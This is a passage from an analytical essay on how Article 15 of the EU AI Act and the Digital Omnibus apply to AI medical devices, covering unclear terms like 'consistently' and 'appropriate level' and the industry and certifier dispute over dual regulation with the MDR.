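The Commission originally proposed to start the duties for devices 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than August 2028. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for, but the duties could begin before the standards are ready. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together, which adds to the work. Under the Omnibus, products that comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also satisfy the cybersecurity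 part of Article 15, but this doesn't help makers of medical devices, because that Act excludes products covered by the MDR.

### Is the law clear enough?

Nolte, Rateike and Finck identify legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15 and compare its terms with those used in machine learning research. They conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. They intend their work to inform standards and guidelines, which would have to turn the Act's general wording into requirements engineers can measure.

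In medicine, the first difficulty is whether "consistently" means only over time or also from one hospital to another. The revised Epic sepsis model did better in Cleveland than in Michigan. If its performance in both places stayed the same for five years, it would be consistent only in the first sense. Article 15 refers to the system's lifecycle, which suggests that only changes over time count. But it also requires systems to be resilient to inconsistencies in their environment, and a lawyer could argue that these include differences between hospitals.

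"Appropriate level" is hard to apply when the three qualities conflict. Suppose making software resistant to manipulated images lowers its sensitivity on normal images from 90% to 87%. The software would miss three more of every 100 ill patients in order to protect against an attack that may never happen. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and cybersecurity but does not rank them.

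The argument for such wording is that EU product laws usually set general aims and leave the details to standards, which are easier to update than laws. The MDR's requirement for "sufficient" accuracy is no more precise, and notified bodies have applied it for years.

This defence is stronger than the similar one for the Guidelines, because a notified body can refuse a certificate and authorities can impose fines. But it is incomplete until the standards exist, because each manufacturer and notified body has to decide what the words mean. Even finished standards may disappoint hospitals, since a standard for all sectors can specify how to choose, measure and report a metric but is unlikely to set how many cancers a mammography system may miss.

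### The dispute over double regulation

Manufacturers object more to having two laws than to the wording. MedTech Europe welcomes the delay it had asked for, but regrets that the Omnibus contains no separate approach for medical technology and leaves companies with parallel requirements. Speakers at a conference in Barcelona also called for a more streamlined framework, according to *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

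Some clinicians share part of this concern. In its *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), the European Association for Nuclear Medicine supports strong rules but considers certification too complex, slow and expensive, especially for software and for devices that hospitals develop themselves. Its complaint is about the MDR, so removing the AI Act's requirements would not solve the problem.

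The objection is convincing for risk management, quality management and monitoring, which both laws regulate in similar ways. It is weaker for training data and declared accuracy metrics, where the AI Act requires information that hospitals have often been unable to obtain. The Omnibus says the Act's requirements complement product law by addressing risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness. Manufacturers can already combine much of the paperwork, but two laws still mean two sets of definitions and more room for disagreement with a notified body.

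Opponents of looser rules are worried about both reforms. The European branch of the International Diabetes Federation (IDF), whose members depend on devices such as glucose monitors, insists in *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026) that patient safety must remain central to the MDR revision. TÜV-Verband objects in *Medizinprodukte* that the Commission's proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits and reduce other controls. In September the association also warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against a "sector exit", its term for taking medical devices out of the AI Act.

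The TÜV organisations earn money from certification, so they benefit financially from more checks, just as manufacturers benefit from fewer. Their warning about the AI Act is still reasonable if the EU removes the Act's requirements before adding equivalent ones to medical device law. The Omnibus prevents such a gap for machinery by obliging the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The same obligation for medical devices would give manufacturers a single law to follow and keep the rules on data, declared accuracy and resistance to attack.
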